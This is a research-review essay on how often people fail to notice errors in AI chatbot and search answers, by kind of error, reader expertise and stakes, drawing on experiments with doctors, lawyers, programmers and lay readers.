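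The main obstacle to comparing the two is the size of the study required. If an AI search tool is wrong 9% of the time, researchers need about 4,400 answers to collect 400 errors, which is enough to estimate the share of errors people miss to within about five percentage points. That means roughly 440 people answering ten questions each with the AI tool, and a similar number using search. The questions would also have to resemble what people really look up.

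A second problem is that AI search and link-based search now often share a page. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, compared ChatGPT with Google over eight days, and had the Google group add "-ai" to every search to remove the AI summary. This kept the two kinds of search separate, but most people don't search that way. Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye Tracking Study*, recorded the eye movements of 36 people on pages with an AI summary above the usual links. People paid more attention to the summary but still looked at the links. The researchers had removed the links inside the summary and didn't measure whether people noticed errors.

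*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven learning experiments with 10,462 people. They support the idea that people gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. One of the experiments has a useful design. According to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, it gave 1,979 people the same results either as a series of linked websites or as a summary.

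Researchers could adapt this by saving a real tool's answers to several thousand ordinary questions, then showing some people each answer with its links and others only a page of search results. Everyone in the AI group would see the same naturally occurring errors, so the researchers would know which questions to compare. But people couldn't phrase the questions themselves, and in the SUV experiment the phrasing largely determined who got a wrong answer.

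## Which errors do users miss most often?

The people who chose the wrong SUV all missed the same error. The chatbot had given them a correct cargo figure, but for the wrong seat position. Chatbots can also get a number wrong, leave out a condition or cite a book that doesn't exist, and people may miss some of these errors more often than others.

Researchers have mostly counted how often models make each kind of error, rather than how often readers miss it. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 40 omissions and ten wrong numbers, and readers miss 20 of the omissions and nine of the wrong numbers. They miss more omissions in total, but only 50% of them, compared with 90% of the wrong numbers.

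*RadMatch* (2026) describes four radiologists who marked the errors in a set of reports, some of which contained up to seven planted errors. Of the 1,582 errors they logged, 57% were invented findings and only 9% were omissions. The low share of omissions could mean that the radiologists overlooked them or that the reports contained few. Finding out would require comparing the number of errors logged with the number planted for each kind.

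### What it takes to notice each kind

The traveller's chatbot could have misled her about her passport in at least seven ways:

| Kind of error | What the chatbot might have told her | What she would need to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Small false detail | The right rule, with the wrong year for when it began | Some knowledge of the rule's history |
| Swapped number or name | Three months instead of six | The right number, from memory or an official page |
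| Figure that is right for a different definition | Six months from her arrival, when the country counts from her return | The exact wording of the rule |
| Overstated conclusion | Airlines always refuse such passports, when the embassy warns only that they may | The embassy's page, and an eye for the word "may" |
| Omission | The right passport rule, but nothing about the visa she also needs | An idea of what a complete answer contains |
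| Faulty step | The right rule, but six months after 10 September given as 10 February | To count the months herself |
| Invented reference | The right rule, credited to a law that doesn't exist | To look up the law |

Only the miscounted date is visible in the answer itself. A single search would expose the swapped number or the invented law. To catch the overstatement or the wrong definition, she would have to find the right page and compare its wording closely with the chatbot's. The omission is even harder to catch, because she has no phrase to look up.

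### Subtle and conspicuous falsehoods

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared small falsehoods with large ones in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: one accurate, one with a subtle falsehood, and one with conspicuous falsehoods. For one question, the accurate answer was "white", the subtle version was "a pale violet hue", and the conspicuous version was a brilliant neon green, described as a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies.

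In January 2024, 419 online workers in the US each rated the accuracy of 18 answers on a five-point scale. Two-thirds of the answers were false. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answers | Rated inaccurate without the warning | Rated inaccurate with the warning | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
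|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | – | – | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehood | 25.3% | 31.8% | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Conspicuous falsehoods | 48.4% | 57.4% | 2.56 | 2.30 |

People flagged subtle falsehoods about half as often as obvious ones. A warning helped people catch somewhat more of both and didn't lower their ratings of accurate answers.

The researchers counted "unsure" as a failure to detect the error, though someone who is unsure may go on to check. People without the warning therefore did not necessarily accept all of the other 75% of subtle falsehoods. Based on the published averages, the share they accepted could be anywhere between about 27% and 75%.

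Besides containing larger errors, the conspicuous false answers made more false claims and sounded sensational, and either difference could have put readers on their guard. One badly wrong number in a sober answer could be as hard to spot as the violet hue. "Minor" in this experiment means hard to notice, and a minor error can still do great harm, as "three months" did to the traveller.

Participants could also click "like" or "dislike", as ChatGPT's users can. They liked 71% of the accurate answers, 52% of the subtly false ones and 34% of the conspicuously false ones. Training a model on such clicks would discourage conspicuous errors more than subtle ones, which could leave users with the errors they are worst at catching.

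### Errors in code and reasoning

Kabir and colleagues' *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) is an early study of programmers, now mostly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5 on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of the model's answers.

The researchers then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to assess ChatGPT's answers alongside human ones. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions. The participants had 20 minutes and could run the code or search the web, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. They missed wrong answers 39% of the time.

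That figure comes from a few dozen judgements, and Kabir and colleagues didn't break it down by kind of error. They noticed that people often missed errors they could have found only by running the code or reading long documentation. This fits the third view, that people skip checks that take too much effort. When asked about the errors they had missed, seven of the 12 participants said they had believed ChatGPT because of its logical explanations and readable solutions, which fits the first view, that good wording persuades.

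The kinds of errors in GPT-3.5's code help explain why they were hard to see. Nearly half were faulty logic, and 39% were misuses of functions or libraries, some of which didn't exist. Only 2% were mistakes in syntax, the grammar of a programming language. Syntax errors are easier to notice because they often stop a program from running, whereas code with faulty logic may run and give a wrong result.

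### Overstated conclusions

An answer can also mislead by making a true finding broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they were based on. They looked for three changes:

- A result about some of the participants becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
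- A result in the past tense, about the people in one study, moves into the present tense.
- A finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes advice to recommend it.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for a simple summary of each, 65 of the summaries did. When they told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. The Claude models' summaries were closest to the originals. For full-length medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by human experts.

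These figures show how often models broaden a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test readers, so their study can't show how often people miss the change. A broader claim isn't always an error, and a change of tense may not affect what a reader believes. They didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions, and they accept that general statements can make science easier to understand.

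When a summary broadens a claim in a way that matters, a reader would have to compare it closely with the original text to notice. People who see only the summary probably miss nearly all such changes, because the broader claim usually sounds at least as plausible as the narrower one. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by asking readers of each version whom a treatment helps.

### Missing facts

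Omissions are common in the notes that AI tools write from recordings of medical appointments. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from one such tool and found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The paper suggests that clinicians may also be less likely to notice something missing than something visibly wrong. This is plausible because a missing fact leaves no text to verify, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out.

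AI reviewers are worse at noticing missing facts than added or altered ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models gave an accurate clinical note a higher score than a copy with one fact removed, added or altered. Guessing would score 50% on this test. Eight versions of the AI reviewer scored between 79% and 94% when a fact was added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when one was removed.

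*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap in AI models that corrected lists of acceptable answers. Two of the models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong entries planted in the lists but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewing text with planted errors missed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. If that is right, omissions were no harder for them to notice than factual errors.

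*CARE* (2026) also found similar rates for the two kinds of error. Three clinicians read medical records or transcripts alongside summaries by a language model. Without help, they highlighted 50% of the important facts missing from the summaries and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that contained hallucinations.

Neither figure is reliable. The clinicians co-wrote the study, and individually they found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions. They also highlighted about 33 sentences per document, and only 15% of these matched the omissions that GPT-5 had listed as the answer key, so they may have found half of the omissions partly because they highlighted so much. For hallucinations, one clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch, so a changed sentence doesn't prove that anyone had noticed the error in it.

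If clinicians really are as good at spotting omissions as they are at spotting other errors, it's probably because they know what a medical note should contain. A doctor who expects a line about allergies can notice when it's missing. The traveller has no such expectation about visas, so she could easily be worse at spotting omissions than wrong numbers.

Fox and colleagues improved their AI reviewers by giving them something like that expectation. The reviewers first listed the facts from the appointment, then looked for each one in the note. They flagged 25% or 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the method, and 3% or 6% of the complete ones. The traveller could likewise write down what she needs to know about passports, visas and vaccinations before she asks, though she can list only the requirements she has heard of.

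Readers can detect some omissions from the text alone. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words of this kind in reports. They caught 62% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. The average is about twice the rate in the experiment by Biro and colleagues, but the tasks were different.

Every answer leaves something out, so experiments on omissions also depend on someone's judgement of what an answer should have included. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same facts, the grades matched barely more often than they would have by chance. Written criteria improved the agreement considerably.

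### Invented references

A chatbot can make a true statement and attach a source that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore treats fabricated citations separately from false claims. Citing a real source that doesn't support the claim is a third kind of error. Nahar and colleagues mention a lawyer who used ChatGPT to draft a legal document and cited a precedent it had made up.

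Experts can overlook invented references too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a language model's answers to scholarly questions. Without a list of errors to look for, few mentioned any particular type of hallucination. One noticed false citation details only because the expert's own name was wrong. With a checklist, five of the ten identified false citation details.

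These counts aren't miss rates, because an expert may notice an error without mentioning it, and a checklist may encourage people to tick boxes. The counts still suggest that effort isn't the whole explanation. Looking up a reference is usually quicker than checking a claim, so the experts may not have thought to look up the references.

### Which miss rates are known

The nearest evidence on swapped names and numbers comes from MEDEC, a set of clinical texts, some of which have a detail replaced with a wrong one. According to Fox and colleagues, one physician correctly judged whether a text contained an error 81% of the time, and another 69%. These figures include the texts without errors, so they aren't miss rates.

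| Kind of error | Evidence on how often people miss it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small false detail | Not flagged 75% of the time, or 68% with a warning, counting "unsure" as a miss (Nahar and colleagues) | Moderate: many participants, but an old model and loose scoring |
| Swapped number or name | No miss rate found | Gap |
| Figure that is right for a different definition | All 27 people who saw the wrong cargo figure | Weak: a single question |
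| Overstated conclusion | No miss rate found | Gap |
| Omission | About 67% to 75% for physicians (Biro and colleagues), 50% for three clinicians (*CARE*) | Weak: few studies, and only experts |
| Faulty step in code | 39% for all wrong answers about programming (Kabir and colleagues) | Weak: 12 people and an old model |
| Faulty step in reasoning | 58% to 80% on short puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | Moderate: many participants, but errors chosen to be tempting |
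| Invented reference | One of ten experts noticed without a checklist | Weak: not a miss rate |

Ranking the kinds of error by these figures would be a mistake. Programmers may have missed fewer errors than Nahar's participants because they could run the code, rather than because faulty code is easier to spot than a false detail. Only Nahar and colleagues, Biro and colleagues and *CARE* compared different kinds of error among the same readers, and only Nahar's comparison involved the general public.

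### Do people miss errors that contradict nothing?

Users might miss many errors because those errors contradict nothing the users know and nothing else in the answer.

Several findings suggest that users tend to miss an error when it contradicts neither what they already know nor the rest of the answer. Few people know a car's cargo space by heart, and everyone who saw the wrong figure accepted it. Most people know enough to reject the claim that space agencies are hiding a neon green secret. The expert who caught the false citation knew the correct spelling of one name in it. Readers who caught errors in ChatGPT's explanations most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself.

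But people also miss errors that contradict information they already have. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the answer "10 cents" conflicts with the prices in the question, but people have to do a sum to see that. They accepted most of the chatbot's wrong answers to such puzzles. In the maze experiments, wrong routes always ran through a wall, but people missed more of them when the route was described in words than when it was drawn as a line. Repetition can also make people believe a statement that conflicts with what they know.

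A contradiction within a document can even be misleading. In some notes, Fox and colleagues removed a finding from the section where it belonged but left a mention of it elsewhere. One AI reviewer scored 79% when every mention was gone and 52%, close to guessing, when a full restatement remained. The leftover mention may have made the note seem complete, when it should have exposed the gap. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on whether people make the same mistake.

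People also reject answers that don't contradict anything. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants why they had judged answers to be false, the most common reason was that the claims couldn't be verified (71%), followed by logical errors and a lack of common sense (58% each). Being suspicious of unverifiable claims helps people catch some fabrications, but it could also lead them to reject surprising claims that are true.

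A weaker version of the rule works better. People tend to miss an error unless something makes them suspicious as they read. Knowing a fact that conflicts with the error can do this, but only if they think of that fact. This version accounts for the effect of the checklist, which reminded the experts to check the citations but contained no information about them.

The weaker rule is harder to test, because an experimenter can't easily see what comes to a reader's mind, and inferring it from whether the reader caught the error would be circular. An experimenter could instead ask people some days beforehand what they know, then vary how easy the conflict is to see. Half of them might read an answer with the correct cargo figure right beside the wrong one, and the other half an answer with the same two figures several paragraphs apart. If the rule is right, the second group will miss more errors.

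If the rule holds, how hard any kind of error is to notice depends on what the reader already knows. A travel agent who books such trips every week would probably question "three months" because she regularly uses a different number, whereas the traveller had no number to compare it with.

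## Does knowing the subject protect people?

The travel agent has the advantage of knowing the subject, but the traveller might have benefited from knowing how AI fails or knowing her own limits. If she had known that chatbots often get official rules wrong, she might have looked this one up. She might also have looked it up if she had realised that she couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

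The three views make different predictions about how much each kind of knowledge should help:

| Kind of knowledge | If wording persuades | If a ready-made answer replaces judgment | If accepting most answers is sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Experts catch more errors because they have more to go on than how an answer reads | Experts catch more errors only if they think about the problem themselves | Experts catch more errors if checking takes them less time |
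| How AI fails | People catch more errors if they learn to discount good writing | It helps little, because people who feel a question is settled don't use what they know | People check more when they learn that a certain kind of answer is often wrong |
| One's own limits | It helps little, because a fluent answer feels like something they already knew | People catch more errors if they notice that they haven't worked out the answer | People check the answers that they couldn't judge unaided |

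### Doctors who received wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical references.

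Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians who got error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who got some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points. On a broader score that also covered their reasoning and proposed next steps, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%.

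These averages seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the whole drop came from those three, the physicians' accuracy on them was about 37 points lower. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with no special expertise solved short puzzles, and their accuracy was about 40 points lower when the chatbot was set to be wrong than when it was set to be right. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the physicians don't seem much better protected.

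Some of the 37 points may reflect help the physicians didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. If physicians without AI would have diagnosed 75% of these cases correctly, about 15 of the points would reflect lost help and 22 would reflect harm. The trial had no group without AI, so the true split is unknown. It also had no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether the course helped.

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience helped radiologists a good deal when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but it didn't fully protect them. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience read about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced read 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

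### Lay readers and doubtful medical answers

People without medical training are less likely to notice a bad medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56% of the answers as highly accurate, and the researchers classed the other 44% as having low accuracy.

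In one experiment, 98 lay readers tried to tell the AI's answers from doctors' answers. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In another, readers who didn't know the source rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow these AI answers, including potentially harmful advice.

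This result is less damning than it sounds. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three of the physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have been acceptable. The doctors' answers were also easy to beat on writing quality. One of them, about taping fingers for American football, was full of typing errors. Readers rated the highly accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, so their ratings may have partly followed accuracy.

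The physicians who judged the answers found faults that lay readers mostly overlooked, but the researchers had asked them to look for faults. A busy doctor who consults a chatbot about a patient has a different aim. The physicians showed bias too, rating the AI's answers more highly when they didn't know their source.

### Invented cases in court

Legal work provides real-world evidence. A lawyer may ask a chatbot for earlier cases that support an argument, receive some that don't exist, and cite them in a court filing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It held 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

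*How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Some involve other legal professionals. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

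Hicks explains that anyone can catch an invented case by looking it up, but seeing that a real case doesn't support an argument takes careful reading. Noticing that a brief gives away a point the client needed takes a lawyer who knows the client and their case. The lawyers who cited invented cases had therefore usually failed to look them up, and without that check their legal knowledge couldn't help them.

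The database can't show how often lawyers miss such errors. With a few exceptions, it covers only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. It also covers the United States better than most countries because court records are easier to obtain there. Charlotin thinks the problem is often exaggerated and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

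The share involving lawyers is also hard to interpret. Suppose lawyers account for 40 of every 100 cases and people representing themselves for the other 60. If lawyers write 80% of all filings that use AI, a filing by someone without a lawyer is six times as likely to end up in the database. If lawyers write 40% of them, both kinds of filing are equally likely to end up there. Nobody knows the real figure, so the count doesn't show how much legal training protects people.

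The trend in the count is also uncertain. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI. But those figures leave 944 cases from before 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases since then, so the counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

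The yearly figures for lawyers have still risen sharply. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), which uses Charlotin's data, counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. Lawyers may have become more careless, but they may also have used AI more, and judges may have become better at spotting invented cases.

### Does it help to know how AI fails?

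By 2026, nearly all lawyers must have known that AI can invent cases. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem persists despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and courses on using AI. Without these warnings, though, filings might have contained even more invented cases.

People who have heard a general warning about AI can also misunderstand the particular tool they use. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who cited invented cases. She believed that her legal AI tool was connected to her firm's research database and checked citations itself, but it didn't. Even tools that do search legal databases hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

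An early experiment on management consultants suggests that the wrong kind of training could do harm. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had a short introduction to using it. The introduction taught them how to write prompts, which may have made them more willing to rely on the model. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones might solve the problem easily.

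Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, looked at what people already knew about AI. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and required them to consult GPT-4o at least once on each. Participants solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5.

People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so reported knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People also rated their own knowledge in a questionnaire, and someone who overrates their understanding of AI may overrate their test score for the same reason, even if knowing about AI doesn't cause overestimation.

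People with more technical knowledge didn't score higher. GPT-4o alone solved 13.65 problems on average, getting about 32% wrong, and people using it did slightly worse. So on average, they added at least as many mistakes as they corrected. Among these users, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

None of these studies compared people who had taken a course on spotting AI errors with people who hadn't. A good trial would assign people to the course at random, then count the wrong answers each group accepted and the right ones it rejected.

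Knowing about a danger may also give people little protection when they want to believe an answer. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from 4TU. Ethics and Technology, argues that understanding chatbots won't protect people from harmful attachment to them, because the problem often lies in what people want. The essay isn't about factual errors, but people might miss some of those for the same reason. The traveller, for example, wanted to hear that her passport was still good enough.

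### How well do people know their own limits?

The first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues is not enough to conclude that AI gives people an inflated idea of their performance. In a second experiment, they had 245 people solve the same problems with GPT-4o and 207 solve them alone. They told both groups that accurate estimates of their scores would earn extra money.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
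|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without AI. GPT-4o helped them solve more problems, and their estimates rose by about as much as their scores.

They were also bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. When comparing one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, where guessing would give 50%. This is a problem for the third view, because people who can't tell which answers are doubtful can't choose to check only those.

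In an experiment with 249 people, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little rather than too much.

### Why experts can still miss errors

To catch an error, people usually have to check the answer, and the check has to work. As a rough approximation:

share of errors caught = share of answers checked × share of errors a check would find

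Knowing the subject improves the second share but can lower the first. These invented readers show how an expert can end up catching fewer errors than a novice:

| Invented reader | Answers checked | Errors a check would find | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful novice | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Expert with time to spare | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Expert in a hurry | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Expert in a hurry, outside her own field | 20% | 40% | 8% |

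The formula leaves out the fact that experts sometimes notice an error without deciding to check anything, as the travel agent would. But they do this only with facts they use often. A heart specialist reading about a rare skin disease may feel as confident as usual while knowing little more than a well-read patient.

Some of the evidence suggests that people miss errors because they don't make the effort to check. Lawyers could have looked up the invented cases, and programmers who missed errors in ChatGPT's answers could have found many of them by running the code.

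The physicians' results are harder to explain. The physicians had about twelve minutes per patient, and Qazi and colleagues didn't vary the time limit. Some may have accepted the wrong diagnosis without much thought, while others may have considered it carefully and found it convincing.

An experiment could separate ability from effort by giving heart specialists and skin specialists the same AI answers, some of them wrong, about both heart and skin disease. Each doctor would be an expert on half the answers and closer to a novice on the rest. Half the doctors would use the answers to advise an invented patient, as they might at work. The others would be told to find the errors and given plenty of time, with a reward for each error they found and a penalty for each correct answer they rejected.

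The doctors searching for errors would show how many errors specialists can catch, and the doctors giving advice would show how many they catch in practice. If specialists found 75% of the errors in their own field when searching but only 40% when advising a patient, they could have caught most of the errors they missed by making more effort. If they found only 35% in the other field even when searching, they would mostly lack the ability to spot the errors, and telling them to be more careful would do little good.

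## Do higher stakes make people check?

Paying specialists for each error they find would help only if people try harder when more depends on the answer. The third view predicts that they will, because checking is worth more when there is more to lose. On the second view, higher stakes should help little, because someone who feels a question is settled has no reason to keep thinking about it.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least once a month, and 39% said that an important or high-stakes subject led them to double-check AI answers. Experiments can show whether people actually check when they have something to lose.

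### Film questions and a chatbot that was nearly always wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know" or leaving the answer blank.

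The researchers picked details that people seldom write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, but its answers still sounded sure. One question was about the car a character drives in the comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. It is a Toyota Aygo, but the model described a 2007 Fiat 500 that reflected her "practical and resourceful nature".

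The first two experiments had no stakes. In Study 1a, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored answers in Study 1b. This time, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and people with it declined 3%.

The other three experiments added financial incentives. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 2, participants were told this rule once, at the start, and rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 repeated the rule with each question and dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing. In Study 4, the model's answer appeared automatically beside every question, much as AI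 summaries do on search pages.

| Group | Declined, Study 2 | Declined, Study 3 | Declined, Study 4 | Correct, Study 2 | Correct, Study 3 | Correct, Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17% | 32% | 35% | 28% | 28% | 27% |
| No AI, stakes | 21% | 41% | 39% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| AI, no stakes | 1% | 2% | 1% | 10% | 11% | 7% |
| AI, stakes | 2% | 8% | 7% | 17% | 16% | 14% |

In Study 2, when there were no stakes, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. People therefore accepted bad answers from the AI even on some questions they would have got right without it.

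Their scores were close to what they would have got by copying the model every time. Two of its 18 stored answers could have earned credit, because the researchers accepted "white" for the uniform and "green" for a cartoon turtle, so copying every answer would have scored 11% at most.

Stakes made people somewhat more independent. In Study 3, people with stakes asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for people without them. Correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, and declined answers from 2% to 8%.

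Asking the AI less often probably explains only part of the gain in correct answers. If people did as well on the questions they didn't ask about as people who had no AI, asking less would account for about two of the five and a half percentage points. The rest presumably came from people who saw the advice and rejected it. Study 4 supports this, because everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, and higher stakes still doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

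Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline to answer more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They didn't find this interaction in any of the three experiments. In Study 3, for example, stakes raised the rate of declining by nine points among people without AI and by six points among people with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI made people decline far less often whether or not they had money at stake.

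Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported that money "barely helped". That's fair if people with AI are compared with people without it. Based on the averages from Study 3, someone with AI and stakes would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for someone with stakes but no AI. But stakes also cut the share of wrong answers among people with AI from 88% to 76%, a real improvement for such small sums.

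### How much can ten cents show?

The ten-cent stake was much lower than the stakes of a medical decision. It wasn't trivial compared with the basic payment of 30 pence, since people could gain or lose up to 60 cents in total, but it may have been too little to make checking worthwhile.

The third view's rule suggests that it was. Participants in Study 2 who had both AI and stakes were about 74% confident in their answers, so they saw roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrong. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth 20 cents. A web search that caught 90% of errors would be worth about five cents, or 14 seconds of work at 20 cents a minute. Looking up the colour of a cartoon turtle could easily take longer. The third view therefore predicts only a small effect at these stakes, so the small effect that appeared doesn't count against it.

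Whether it is sensible to trust advice depends on what people have reason to expect from it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know that, and better models did well on the same questions. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave an acceptable answer to five of the six questions, missing only the one about the car. Someone who copied either model would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored alone.

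The payment rule also made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People who were 74% confident therefore had good reason to answer, but they were overconfident, and a larger reward doesn't by itself help anyone learn that a chatbot is bad at film trivia.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express a similar point as a formula. They compare accepting an AI's answer with working the answer out alone. Accepting is the better choice when

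P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(person) are the chances that the AI and the person would each be right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one.

Suppose the effort costs two cents, and the reward and penalty are 10 cents each. Saving the effort is then worth 2/20, or 10 percentage points of accuracy, so someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept an AI that is right only 70% of the time. If the reward and penalty rise to a dollar each, the AI has to be right 79% of the time. Higher stakes make saving effort a weaker reason to accept a less accurate AI, but they don't make it sensible to prefer one's own answer to that of an AI one believes to be more accurate. People without AI got only about 28% of the film questions right, so they had little reason to prefer their own guesses and needed to decline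 or look the answer up.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up. They also didn't vary how the advice was worded, so its confident details may have helped to persuade people, as the first view suggests.

### Larger rewards and more serious subjects

One experiment with larger stakes had the opposite result. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in cartoon creatures, first alone and then with suggestions from an image classifier. The classifier was wrong on 12 of the 40 images. One group expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other expected up to £4.50, needed higher accuracy to keep all of it, and read that the disease was life-threatening.

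People with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the classifier's wrong suggestions. When the classifier contradicted a correct first diagnosis, the typical person in the high-stakes group kept their diagnosis 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (a difference that could be due to chance).

This counts against the third view but doesn't refute it. Participants could look harder at the image, but they had no independent source that could confirm the right answer. Johnson suggests that people who were unsure of their own judgment deferred to the AI under pressure. The typical rating of the task's importance was also the highest on the scale in both groups, so the higher stakes may not have felt much higher.

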